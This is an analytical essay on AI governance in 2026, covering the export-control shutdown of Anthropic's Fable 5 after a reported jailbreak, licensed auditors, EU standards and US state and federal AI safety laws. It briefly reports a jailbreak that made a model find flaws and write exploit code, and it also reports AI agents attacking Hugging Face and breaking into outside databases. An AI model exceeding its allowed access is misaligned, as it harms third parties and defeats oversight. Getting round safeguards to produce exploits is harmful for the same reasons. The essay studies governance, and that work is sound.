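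Anthropic's explanation was that researchers at Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service but also develops competing AI models. Its report could still be right, but an authority should hear from both companies before acting on one company's private warning about another.

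On 12 June Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic called the flaws minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. In its tests over the next two weeks, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

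If those results are right, shutting down Fable 5 barely reduced the remaining risk from this technique, R, because an attacker could do the same work with a model still on sale.

The government could answer that the jailbreak mattered as evidence about the safeguards as a whole, which were all that kept ordinary users from the abilities of Mythos 5. If researchers had found a small gap within three days, somebody else might soon find a large one, and Anthropic expected that people would eventually discover jailbreaks that unlock a wide range of cyber abilities. This concern is reasonable, but it applies to every frontier model with similar safeguards, and Anthropic argued that applying the same standard consistently would stop nearly all new releases.

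The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined both the original safeguards and a later version. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The order came from the same department as the testers, but other agencies had not reviewed it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the law required no such review.

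#### The legal power

Export controls are rules about what American companies may send abroad. Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export regulation also lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The department can impose this requirement by writing privately to one company.

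It is unclear whether a person who types a question into Fable 5 and reads the reply has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt it. The user never sees the model's source code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The department had also traditionally treated cloud computing as outside the export rules. Mayer Brown adds that the department had issued three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Congress would have little need for that bill if the department already had the power.

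The government's best legal argument concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this, so access can leak some of the technology. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can, with difficulty, work out a program's source code from the finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the program as giving away the code. Even if distillation did count as giving away the technology, it would not explain why a regulation aimed at military intelligence in a few countries should cover every foreigner. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported ability to support attacks gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls the order's worldwide reach unprecedented.

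#### Review and relief

Anthropic could apply for a licence, but only to the department that had imposed the requirement. Members of Congress could ask questions, and some did in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated 18 June. A court could review the order, and on 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it, arguing that it exceeded the department's powers. None of these routes gave Anthropic a quick, independent decision on whether the jailbreak was serious.

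The company negotiated instead. On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but he kept the licence requirement on Fable 5. For four days, selected organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 remained off. This makes sense if the department was judging the users as well as the model, since the organisations it approved operate or defend critical infrastructure, and Fable 5 had been open to anyone.

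Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests.

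The government asked another developer to limit a release in the same month. Mayer Brown does not name the company, but its account fits OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI announced on 26 June that it had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, would first release them to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a "short-term step" and the strongest path to wider availability, and said it would help the administration develop a repeatable process for later models.

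OpenAI's agreement is weak evidence that the request was reasonable. A competitor had lost its main product two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to agree even to an unreasonable request.

Supporters of a strong authority can fairly point out that the order worked quickly, did not last long and led to tighter safeguards. It also showed how little a company can do when an official acts without a published standard. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to use a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Under the strictest version of its own framework, the department would have needed a finding of significant risk from Anthropic or an independent evaluator, not just Amazon's report. That requirement would have prevented an unnecessary shutdown if the jailbreak was minor, but delayed a necessary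 one if it was serious.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Four months before the Fable order, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. This label marks a supplier as a danger to the systems that depend on it. The two sides disagreed about how the military could use Anthropic's models. The company wanted assurances that the government would not use them to spy on Americans or deploy autonomous weapons, and the department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose.

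Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco paused the administration's plan to cut ties with the company while the case continued. She found the national security rationale questionable and wrote that the move appeared "designed to punish" Anthropic for seeking those assurances. She delayed her order for a week to let the government appeal, which it planned to do, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI*. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington, which was hearing a separate case brought by Anthropic, refused to stop the Pentagon from blacklisting the company. The two courts had reached different conclusions on the same issues, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026).

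The government thus penalised Anthropic in February for insisting on limits and in June for having limits that were too easy to evade. But Fable's classifiers restrict what the public can do with a model, while the terms Anthropic wanted from the Pentagon restrict what the government can do with one. Officials could defend both actions on the principle that the government should decide who may use a powerful model and for what purpose. This is a serious argument, because generals answer to elected politicians and nobody elected Anthropic's managers. Hatheway's complaint about the discretion of a few executives applies to Anthropic's contract terms as much as to its releases.

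But the government is a customer as well as a regulator. It gains from looser limits on its own use of AI, so in a dispute about surveillance it is judging its own case, much as a developer does when it approves its own model. If one authority had the final say on how much safety is required, it would also have the final say on safeguards against itself. Madison would give the decision to a body with its own powers and little stake in the outcome, a description that partly fits the courts in this case. A company can refuse to sell on terms it dislikes, and a department can buy from someone else, but designating the company a security risk goes well beyond ending a contract.

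Some observers suspected that the Fable order was another attempt to punish Anthropic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, left open whether it was that or a misguided security measure. The evidence for punishment is circumstantial. The department singled out one company, acted in private and gave no reasons. But Lutnick dropped the controls within three weeks, and officials from the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the White House had been working with Anthropic on AI security since April. The government also approached OpenAI, but only with a request, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. That may be because Fable 5 was already on sale, or because of the earlier quarrel. Outsiders could have judged this more easily if the department had published its reasons.

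### Voluntary review before release

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, issued ten days before the Fable directive, was milder. It set up the voluntary review of up to 30 days, with no power to refuse a release. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) called it an important step, but added that many people were asking whether the law could keep up.

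Such a review draws on government testers' knowledge of threats that a company cannot see, and it gives operators of critical systems time to repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. It also adds little burden for a developer that was going to spend those weeks testing anyway.

The Fable case shows two weaknesses. First, government testers had worked on the model's safeguards before the launch, but Amazon's researchers still found a way round them within days. A month of testing can reduce such surprises but cannot rule them out, so someone also has to monitor a model after its release. Second, a favourable review did not protect Anthropic, because a different part of the same department could still withdraw the model. Although the review is voluntary, the government may still impose consequences on a developer that displeases it.

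Developers and the public also cannot see the criteria that the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models the procedure covers. This secrecy is defensible, because a detailed list of dangerous abilities could reveal to a hostile state what American intelligence fears, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But a company cannot appeal effectively against a standard it has never seen, and outsiders cannot check that officials apply it equally to favoured and unpopular companies.

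Much of the secrecy is avoidable. An examining board can publish its syllabus and pass mark without publishing the questions. Mayer Brown suggest that once the department knows which technical features worry it, it could publish them in a temporary category of its export control list, so that every developer would know the threshold. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have begun to draft a common scale for jailbreaks with four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first. With a shared scale, the two sides would still have to settle when the government should act, but they would be arguing about the same facts.

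The administration may still change the procedure. The Super Intelligence Force must deliver its 120-day report by early 2027. If it considers who should be able to block a model, its members will be advising the president on the extent of his own power. Hobbes wanted such power to be undivided, but he also thought the best counsellors were those with the least to gain from giving bad advice.

### Limits on the authority

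The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has called for limits on what the government may do about AI. Government actions in the summer of 2026 also drew criticism. EFF argues that export controls are especially open to abuse when officials impose them alone and without clear standards. It compares the Fable order to earlier attempts to restrict encryption software, in which judges found that the government had gone too far. Amodei wants a regulator, but he accepts the economist Friedrich Hayek's related point that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated costs and benefits, so their rules can be burdensome without being effective.

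A supporter of a public authority can reply that the government shut down Fable 5 even though no federal AI safety statute existed. Officials had no specific power to do so, but they used an export law that fitted badly and had no suitable procedure for appeals. Just Security argued at the time that unless the government was willing to consider broader safety rules, it might be left with only one-off private directives, which leave both the industry and the public guessing about the threat. A statute could limit the authority to named dangers and require it to publish its reasons and give the company a quick hearing. EFF also accepts that the real cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may justify limited regulation.

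Under Anthropic's framework, the agency could impose a temporary restriction when a catastrophe seems imminent, and the restriction would lapse after a fixed period unless a court upheld it. Under that rule, Lutnick could still have acted on a Friday evening, but he would soon have had to show a judge why a flaw that Haiku 4.5 could also exploit justified withdrawing Fable 5. The outcome might have been the same, because judges are not experts on jailbreaks and often defer to the government on national security. But the government would have had to produce evidence, and Anthropic could have responded to it.

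This reply is incomplete because creating a carefully limited power does not remove the old ones. Jayapal's office states that her charter system would not replace existing federal law, so a future commerce secretary with a weak case could avoid the charter authority and send an export letter instead. To restrain officials, Congress would also have to limit the export power. It could, for example, let the Commerce Department keep a model from foreign military users but require it to go through the safety regulator before withdrawing the model from the public.

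## Licensed auditors and standards bodies as judges

In the dispute over Fable 5, no independent body had the job of deciding how serious the jailbreak was. A government could create such bodies by licensing independent verifiers, private organisations that check developers' safety claims. It could also let technical committees write the standards that developers must meet. Either arrangement would bring in experts who work for neither the developer nor a politician. Whether those experts also decide how much risk is acceptable depends on how precisely the government instructs them.

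### How a regulatory market works

The best-known plan for licensed verifiers comes from Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*. Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, a company that the plan would regulate. They argue that legislatures and agencies cannot turn broad demands into technical requirements quickly enough, which they call a technical deficit. If governments leave the details to industry instead, private companies make choices about values that should be answerable to citizens, which they call a democratic deficit. A regulatory market should reduce both:

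1. The government sets an outcome. This can be a measurement, such as how often a bank's system approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a "reasonably low" rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The government requires each company to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the company chooses which one.
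4. The regulator writes detailed requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations.
5. The government audits the regulators against the outcome it set.

The first step separates the plan from self-regulation. In an earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Clark and Hadfield stress that the government, not the regulated companies, determines the overall outcomes.

Competition gives private regulators a reason to invent cheaper and better ways of checking. Hadfield and Clark imagine a regulator that uses machine learning to sample and audit a bank's transactions automatically, and they doubt the public sector would build such tools. A private regulator could also work in many countries if each licensed it, and governments could agree to recognise tests done elsewhere.

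| Question | Who answers it in a regulatory market |
|---|---|
| **How large is the risk?** | The private regulator, using its own methods |
| **How much risk is acceptable?** | The government, when it sets the outcome |
| **Which safeguards are enough?** | The private regulator, through its detailed requirements |
| **Who checks?** | The private regulator checks the developer, and the government checks the regulator |
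| **Who can stop a release?** | Whoever the government gives that power, which could be the regulator |

In principle, elected officials set T, the highest acceptable risk, and experts estimate R, the risk that remains. But if the government asks only for a "reasonably low" risk, someone still has to turn that phrase into a number. One regulator might read it as 1 in 10,000 a year and another as 1 in 100,000. If the government licensed both, each developer could choose its own T by picking a regulator.

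A numerical limit avoids this problem but is hard to enforce when the harm is rare. Suppose each developer is allowed at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a regulator oversees ten developers for five years. If every developer is exactly at the limit, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is 0.999^50, or about 95%. If the regulator is so lax that the true risk is ten times higher, the chance is still 0.99^50, or about 60%. The government could therefore learn little from a clean record about whether the regulator was doing its job.

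Officials can learn more from near misses, which are more common than actual failures, and from the regulator's test methods. But judging those methods takes much of the technical skill that governments lack and that regulatory markets were meant to supply. Hadfield and Clark accept that these markets will not work in all circumstances. The markets should work best where failures are frequent enough to count, as with bank fraud, and less well for the disasters people fear most from frontier models.

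### What California and Illinois have enacted

California passed a weak version of the plan, SB 813, in 2026. The bill's source was Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). In an early version, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. In an injury lawsuit, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the evidence showed otherwise. In a later version, according to a California Assembly analysis, a state commission would have written both minimum and advanced safety standards.

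The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September omits both the presumption and the commission. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A verifier may charge market rates to the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

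No developer has to hire one of these verifiers, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. In a lawsuit, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under SB 813, California will decide who is competent to check a model, but not how safe the model has to be. The bill therefore leaves out two steps of the regulatory market, the government's setting of the required outcome and the developer's duty to hire a verifier.

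A companion law, AB 1405, covers anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law on AI. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register with the same agency before selling or carrying out such an audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To register, they describe their methods and list any certifications, but they need not pass a test. They may not audit their own work, and they must tell the company what they could not examine. That last duty is useful because a favourable report means little if the auditor saw only what the developer chose to show.

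The legislature weakened one of the rules on independence. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the company later still has a reason to be lenient.

Illinois went further by making audits compulsory in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. The law applies to companies with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a safety framework, much as California's SB 53 already requires, and hire a third party every year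 to audit its compliance.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose and pay the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on company premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. If the developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue, and for the largest it is a much smaller share.

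| | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who approves the auditor** | The Government Operations Agency designates qualified verifiers | The same agency registers auditors | No state body; the developer must choose someone competent |
| **Who pays** | The assessed company may pay, but not by result | The audited company may pay reasonable compensation | The developer, but not by result |
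| **What a good report gives the developer** | The audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit | No state endorsement | Published evidence of compliance, but no immunity |
| **When duties begin** | Agency criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | Audits from 1 January 2028 |

Illinois will require developers to hire auditors, but no state body will have vetted them. A developer could use a verifier vetted and designated under California's voluntary scheme, but even then no public body would have set the acceptable level of risk. The Illinois law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, but it sets no limit on the probability of one. Developers define their own thresholds and explain how they did so. An auditor could therefore report full compliance for a company that faithfully followed a framework tolerating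 a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe.

Auditing developers against their own thresholds still has some value, because developers may be less willing to set a reckless threshold if they must publish it, and an auditor can catch a company that breaks its promises. But the auditor only checks compliance (the fourth question), and the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable (the second).

### Evaluators inside the company

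Developers have also promised outside checks that no law requires. In his essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accept embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can follow a model's development, whereas an ordinary tester may see only the finished model for a few weeks. OpenAI's November agreement with four outside assessors fits this approach.

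Embedding evaluators with developers addresses a problem that neither a yearly audit nor a pre-release review can solve. The summer's break-ins happened during the developers' own tests, when an embedded evaluator could have been watching. An evaluator who sees the daily work can also notice when staff skip a procedure that looks sound on paper.

But a developer that invites an evaluator can also decline one. Three days before Amodei's essay, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but a check is weaker when the company being examined decides who carries it out. A legal duty to engage external evaluators, like the one in Anthropic's June framework, would at least prevent a company from dropping external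 evaluation altogether when it became inconvenient. Evaluators who spend months among a developer's staff may also come to see its problems as the staff do, and they can only warn about those problems unless the developer or a law gives them a veto.

### An industry regulator

Developers could instead create a self-regulatory organisation, a membership body that writes rules for an industry and disciplines members who break them. The signatories of the White House Accord took a small step in this direction by agreeing to develop common standards themselves. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that regulates thousands of American brokerage firms.

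A standards body could reduce the pressure on each developer to loosen its own safety rules because a rival might. The body would know the technology and could change its standards in weeks. If companies needed membership to do business, and the body could expel them, they would face a penalty for breaking a promise to be careful.

In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman argue that private bodies have handled technical coordination well but have needed the state for much of the rest. (Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, and both have an interest in licensed verifiers.) American railways standardised time zones, track gauges and signals through their own association. FINRA, however, works under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. Hadfield and Freedman argue that without such backing, a self-regulatory body can do little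 to punish a member beyond damaging its reputation. It may also weaken political support for binding rules by making the industry look accountable.

Their stronger point is that a private standards body represents only its own members' values. If six developers agree that a 1 in 1,000 risk is acceptable, their agreement binds only those six and does not justify the risk to a hospital patient. Government supervision would help only if the supervisor could change the accepted level of risk. A supervisor that merely confirmed that the body had followed its own procedures would be in the same position as the Illinois auditor.

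### How European committees write the standards

The European Union relies more on technical standards. Its AI Act gives no figure for the acceptable risk of a high-risk system and leaves much of the detail to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards organisations. The European Commission asks them for a standard, a joint technical committee of experts drafts it, and the national members vote on it. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a system that meets the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

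Standards are voluntary, but a developer that does not follow one must prove in another way that it complies with the law, so most will follow it. For most kinds of high-risk system, developers also assess their own compliance. In those cases, a private committee decides what is enough to comply, and the developer judges whether it has met that standard.

Before the Act became law, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making. Hadfield and Clark cite their article to support the charge of a democratic deficit. For example, a committee might write a standard for software that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first. The committee can set how many dangerous delays are too many, which is a judgement about whose safety matters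 and how much. Or it can require each developer to choose its own limit, as the international standard on risk management for medical devices does with acceptable risk. Either way, no elected body sets the limit. Large companies can also afford to send engineers to years of committee meetings, which few patients' groups can do.

Defenders can reply that public bodies keep control, because the Commission decides which standards to request and can refuse to publish them. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a published standard, and the Commission can write its own specifications if the committees fail to produce an adequate one. Courts still interpret the Act. Defenders can also argue that a legislature would do a poor job of writing test procedures for every kind of AI system.

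This is a good defence of letting committees decide how to measure an error rate, but a weaker one of letting them decide what rate is acceptable. Officials can only object to choices they notice, and a choice about values may look like another technical clause in a long document. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by setting the acceptable rate themselves and asking the committee only for the tests. Hadfield and Freedman favour the same division, saying that governments should specify outcomes, such as emissions levels or accident rates, and leave the methods to others. The committee has also been slow, missing its original deadline of April 2025.

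### Shopping for a lenient verifier

The main objection to licensed verifiers is that developers will choose the most lenient one. A verifier that fails models may lose its customers to one that passes them. This problem is worse in frontier AI because there are few customers. If a verifier has six clients who pay equal fees, annoying one of them puts a sixth of its income at risk.

Shopping for verifiers does harm even if every verifier is honest. Suppose four verifiers each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their errors are independent. A developer that must accept the first verdict gets a pass 20% of the time. If it can quietly try all four and publish the best result, its chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8^4, or about 59%. Requiring developers to disclose every verifier they approach would remove much of this advantage.

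The California and Illinois laws forbid making an auditor's pay depend on the result. A developer therefore cannot offer a bonus for a pass, but it can still hire a different auditor the next year.

Random assignment would stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. A public agency would draw each developer's verifier from a list of licensed ones, perhaps for a fixed term, so a verifier could not attract more work by being lenient. But Hadfield and Clark expect competition for customers to produce better methods, and a lottery removes much of the reward for having them. The agency could restore some of that reward by giving more assignments to verifiers that do well when a second team repeats a sample of their audits. AB 1405 would make these repeat audits easier in California because it requires auditors to keep the documents behind their findings for ten years. Random assignment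 also requires several verifiers who can do the work, and there may be only two or three for the most advanced models.

Developers would pay a levy into a public fund that pays the verifiers, so that no verifier is paid directly by the company it checks. Illinois law already charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering the Act, and the legislature could extend that charge to cover audits. The fund would have to pay for computing as well as staff. When the non-profit METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, it used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. An investigator that will need free access again depends on the company even if it never accepts a fee, though this does not show that METR softened its findings.

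Pooled payment and random assignment work better together, because pooled payment alone would leave the developer free to pick a lenient verifier, and random assignment alone would leave room for a dispute over the bill. A field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat found that a package including both made reports more accurate. Using both also gives the agency that runs the draw and the fund a good deal of power. An official could punish a company by sending it the harshest verifier every year, so the draw has to be open to inspection.

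Liability would give verifiers a financial reason to be careful, because people injured by an AI system could sue a verifier that had negligently approved it. But a verifier worth $20 million has even less to lose than the developer if a model it approved causes $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers could require verifiers to carry insurance, which would give insurers, with much more money at stake, a reason to monitor them. Hadfield and Freedman point out that insurers cannot price AI risk until the law makes clear who is liable for what.

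The developer's own liability matters too. Hadfield and Freedman favour rewarding verification in court, and they cite an Ohio bill that would presume a developer took reasonable care if it had submitted to a licensed verifier, much like the clause that California dropped. A voluntary scheme needs some reward like this, or few developers will join. But the more a pass helps in court, the more a developer gains by finding a lenient verifier. California's rule that an audit is relevant but not conclusive reduces this temptation, but it also gives developers less reason to have an audit at all. A legal duty like the one in Illinois avoids the dilemma, because the state does not have to reward developers for doing what the law already requires.

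Losing its licence is the heaviest penalty a verifier faces. Hadfield and Freedman would let the government revoke a licence if the verifier misled the government, lost its independence or fell behind the technology. SB 813 requires California's agency to write procedures for suspending or ending a designation on similar grounds, whereas Illinois issues no licence to revoke. Suppose leniency earns a verifier an extra $5 million a year, and its licence is worth $50 million in future profits. The threat of revocation deters leniency only if the chance of losing the licence is above 10% a year. Catastrophes are too rare to expose a lax verifier, so the government would have to find it by repeating audits and investigating near misses. Revoking a licence might also leave several developers with nobody qualified to check them. The government may be unwilling to do that, so lesser penalties, such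 as a ban on taking new clients, may be more credible.

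## Several governments setting requirements at once

An auditor's licence only means something if a government issues it, and several governments now regulate the same models. From January 2027, the largest developers will have to comply with safety laws in California, New York and the European Union, and Illinois will start requiring audits a year later. None of these governments can overrule the others. Political scientists call this polycentric governance.

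### How overlapping authorities can work

A polycentric system has several decision-making centres that are formally independent, overlap in what they cover, and adjust to one another. In 1961, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren applied the idea to American metropolitan areas, where dozens of cities, counties and water districts served one population. Such authorities may compete, make agreements, or take a conflict to a central body such as a court, so the system can have a final judge even though no single authority sets all the rules.

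Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, tested the idea on police departments. She and her colleagues found that the best scale depended on the task. Small and medium-sized departments generally served similar neighbourhoods better than large ones did, but crime laboratories worked better when many departments shared them. She later applied the approach to climate change. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) summarises the argument that governments at several levels can start acting without waiting for a global agreement, try different policies and learn from the results.

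For AI, the best argument for several authorities is that there is no single point of failure. If federal officials misjudge a danger or give in to lobbying, California's law still applies. Several authorities can also try different rules, which is valuable because nobody yet knows whether yearly audits work better than published safety plans. Local knowledge matters less than it does in policing, since a frontier model behaves the same way in Utah as in New York. But a state may know more about the weaknesses of its own hospitals and water utilities.

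The drawbacks are conflict, duplication and gaps. Two governments may require incompatible things, or each may ask for its own version of the same report. They may also both fail to address a danger because each expects the other to deal with it.

### California's first year

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report with each new frontier model. All frontier developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. It does not set an acceptable level of risk, so developers still choose their own.

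*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report the Carnegie Endowment published in November, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Developers know most about the technology, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose their reasons, while public bodies check their claims.

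Over the first year, dangers that had been hypothetical were documented, including models that broke into outside databases. But the same report concludes that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models, get enough information about serious incidents, and develop a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building better ones. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and the California office that receives the incident reports, so they know the system well but are not detached from it.

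A developer cannot report an incident it hasn't noticed, so a state that requires developers to report incidents also needs reports from victims and outside researchers. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July attack on it before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows SB 53 closely but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. The similarity makes compliance easier, but it also means states can learn little from comparing the two laws.

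### The attempt to override state laws

In July 2025, before SB 53 passed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast.

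The Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for naming onerous state AI laws. According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), the threat to broadband funds still influenced Virginia's legislators to hold back. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader, calling the bill "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

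In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based on giving people notice. It did so before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, Broadband Breakfast reported. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the change. But in these states the administration could influence the outcome without a court confirming that it could override state law. It also had influence without a clear legal power when it requested a delay to GPT-5.6.

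A statute would be more durable. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but did not explain how this differed from pre-emption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

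### What the FRONTIER Act would put in their place

The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), in July. Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside audits, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risks. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect children, and apply general laws that do not single out developers. Section 9 has no expiry date, unlike the three-year freeze in the June draft.

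The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves two important questions for a court to decide. One is whether "new" covers duties that a state imposed before Congress acted. The sponsors evidently think so, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The other is whether a state could ban models above a certain level of risk. The three areas include any requirement to get a certificate or other approval before release, but they do not plainly include a ban with no disclosure, audit or report.

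In exchange, the bill would create a federal standard. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether they had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

This definition gives a test for acceptable risk, but the test could be very permissive. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and had a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is 5% of $1 trillion, or $50 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. The calculation also ignores who gains and who loses. Customers and shareholders might get most of the benefits while strangers bear most of the risk.

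Section 8 would give the secretary of commerce the final decision in an emergency, subject to review. The secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first with a provisional order of up to 45 days and then with a 90-day final order, renewable on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. The government's export controls shut down Fable 5 for 18 days, and a provisional order under this bill could have lasted that long without such review.

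Section 8 would be the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, which would close off much of the route the commerce secretary used against Fable 5. An official who cited a different danger, such as foreign espionage, could still argue that this limit on federal power did not apply.

Under the July bill, the federal government would write the rules, but states could also enforce them. State attorneys general could choose to receive the developers' reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day, though a federal lawsuit over the same violations would take priority.

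On 19 November Trahan proposed floor pre-emption instead, which would preserve state laws more protective than the bill. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits concerning recursive self-improvement, a gap in California's law. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to these changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November. Any bill that fails to pass before this Congress ends in early January has to start again in the next one.

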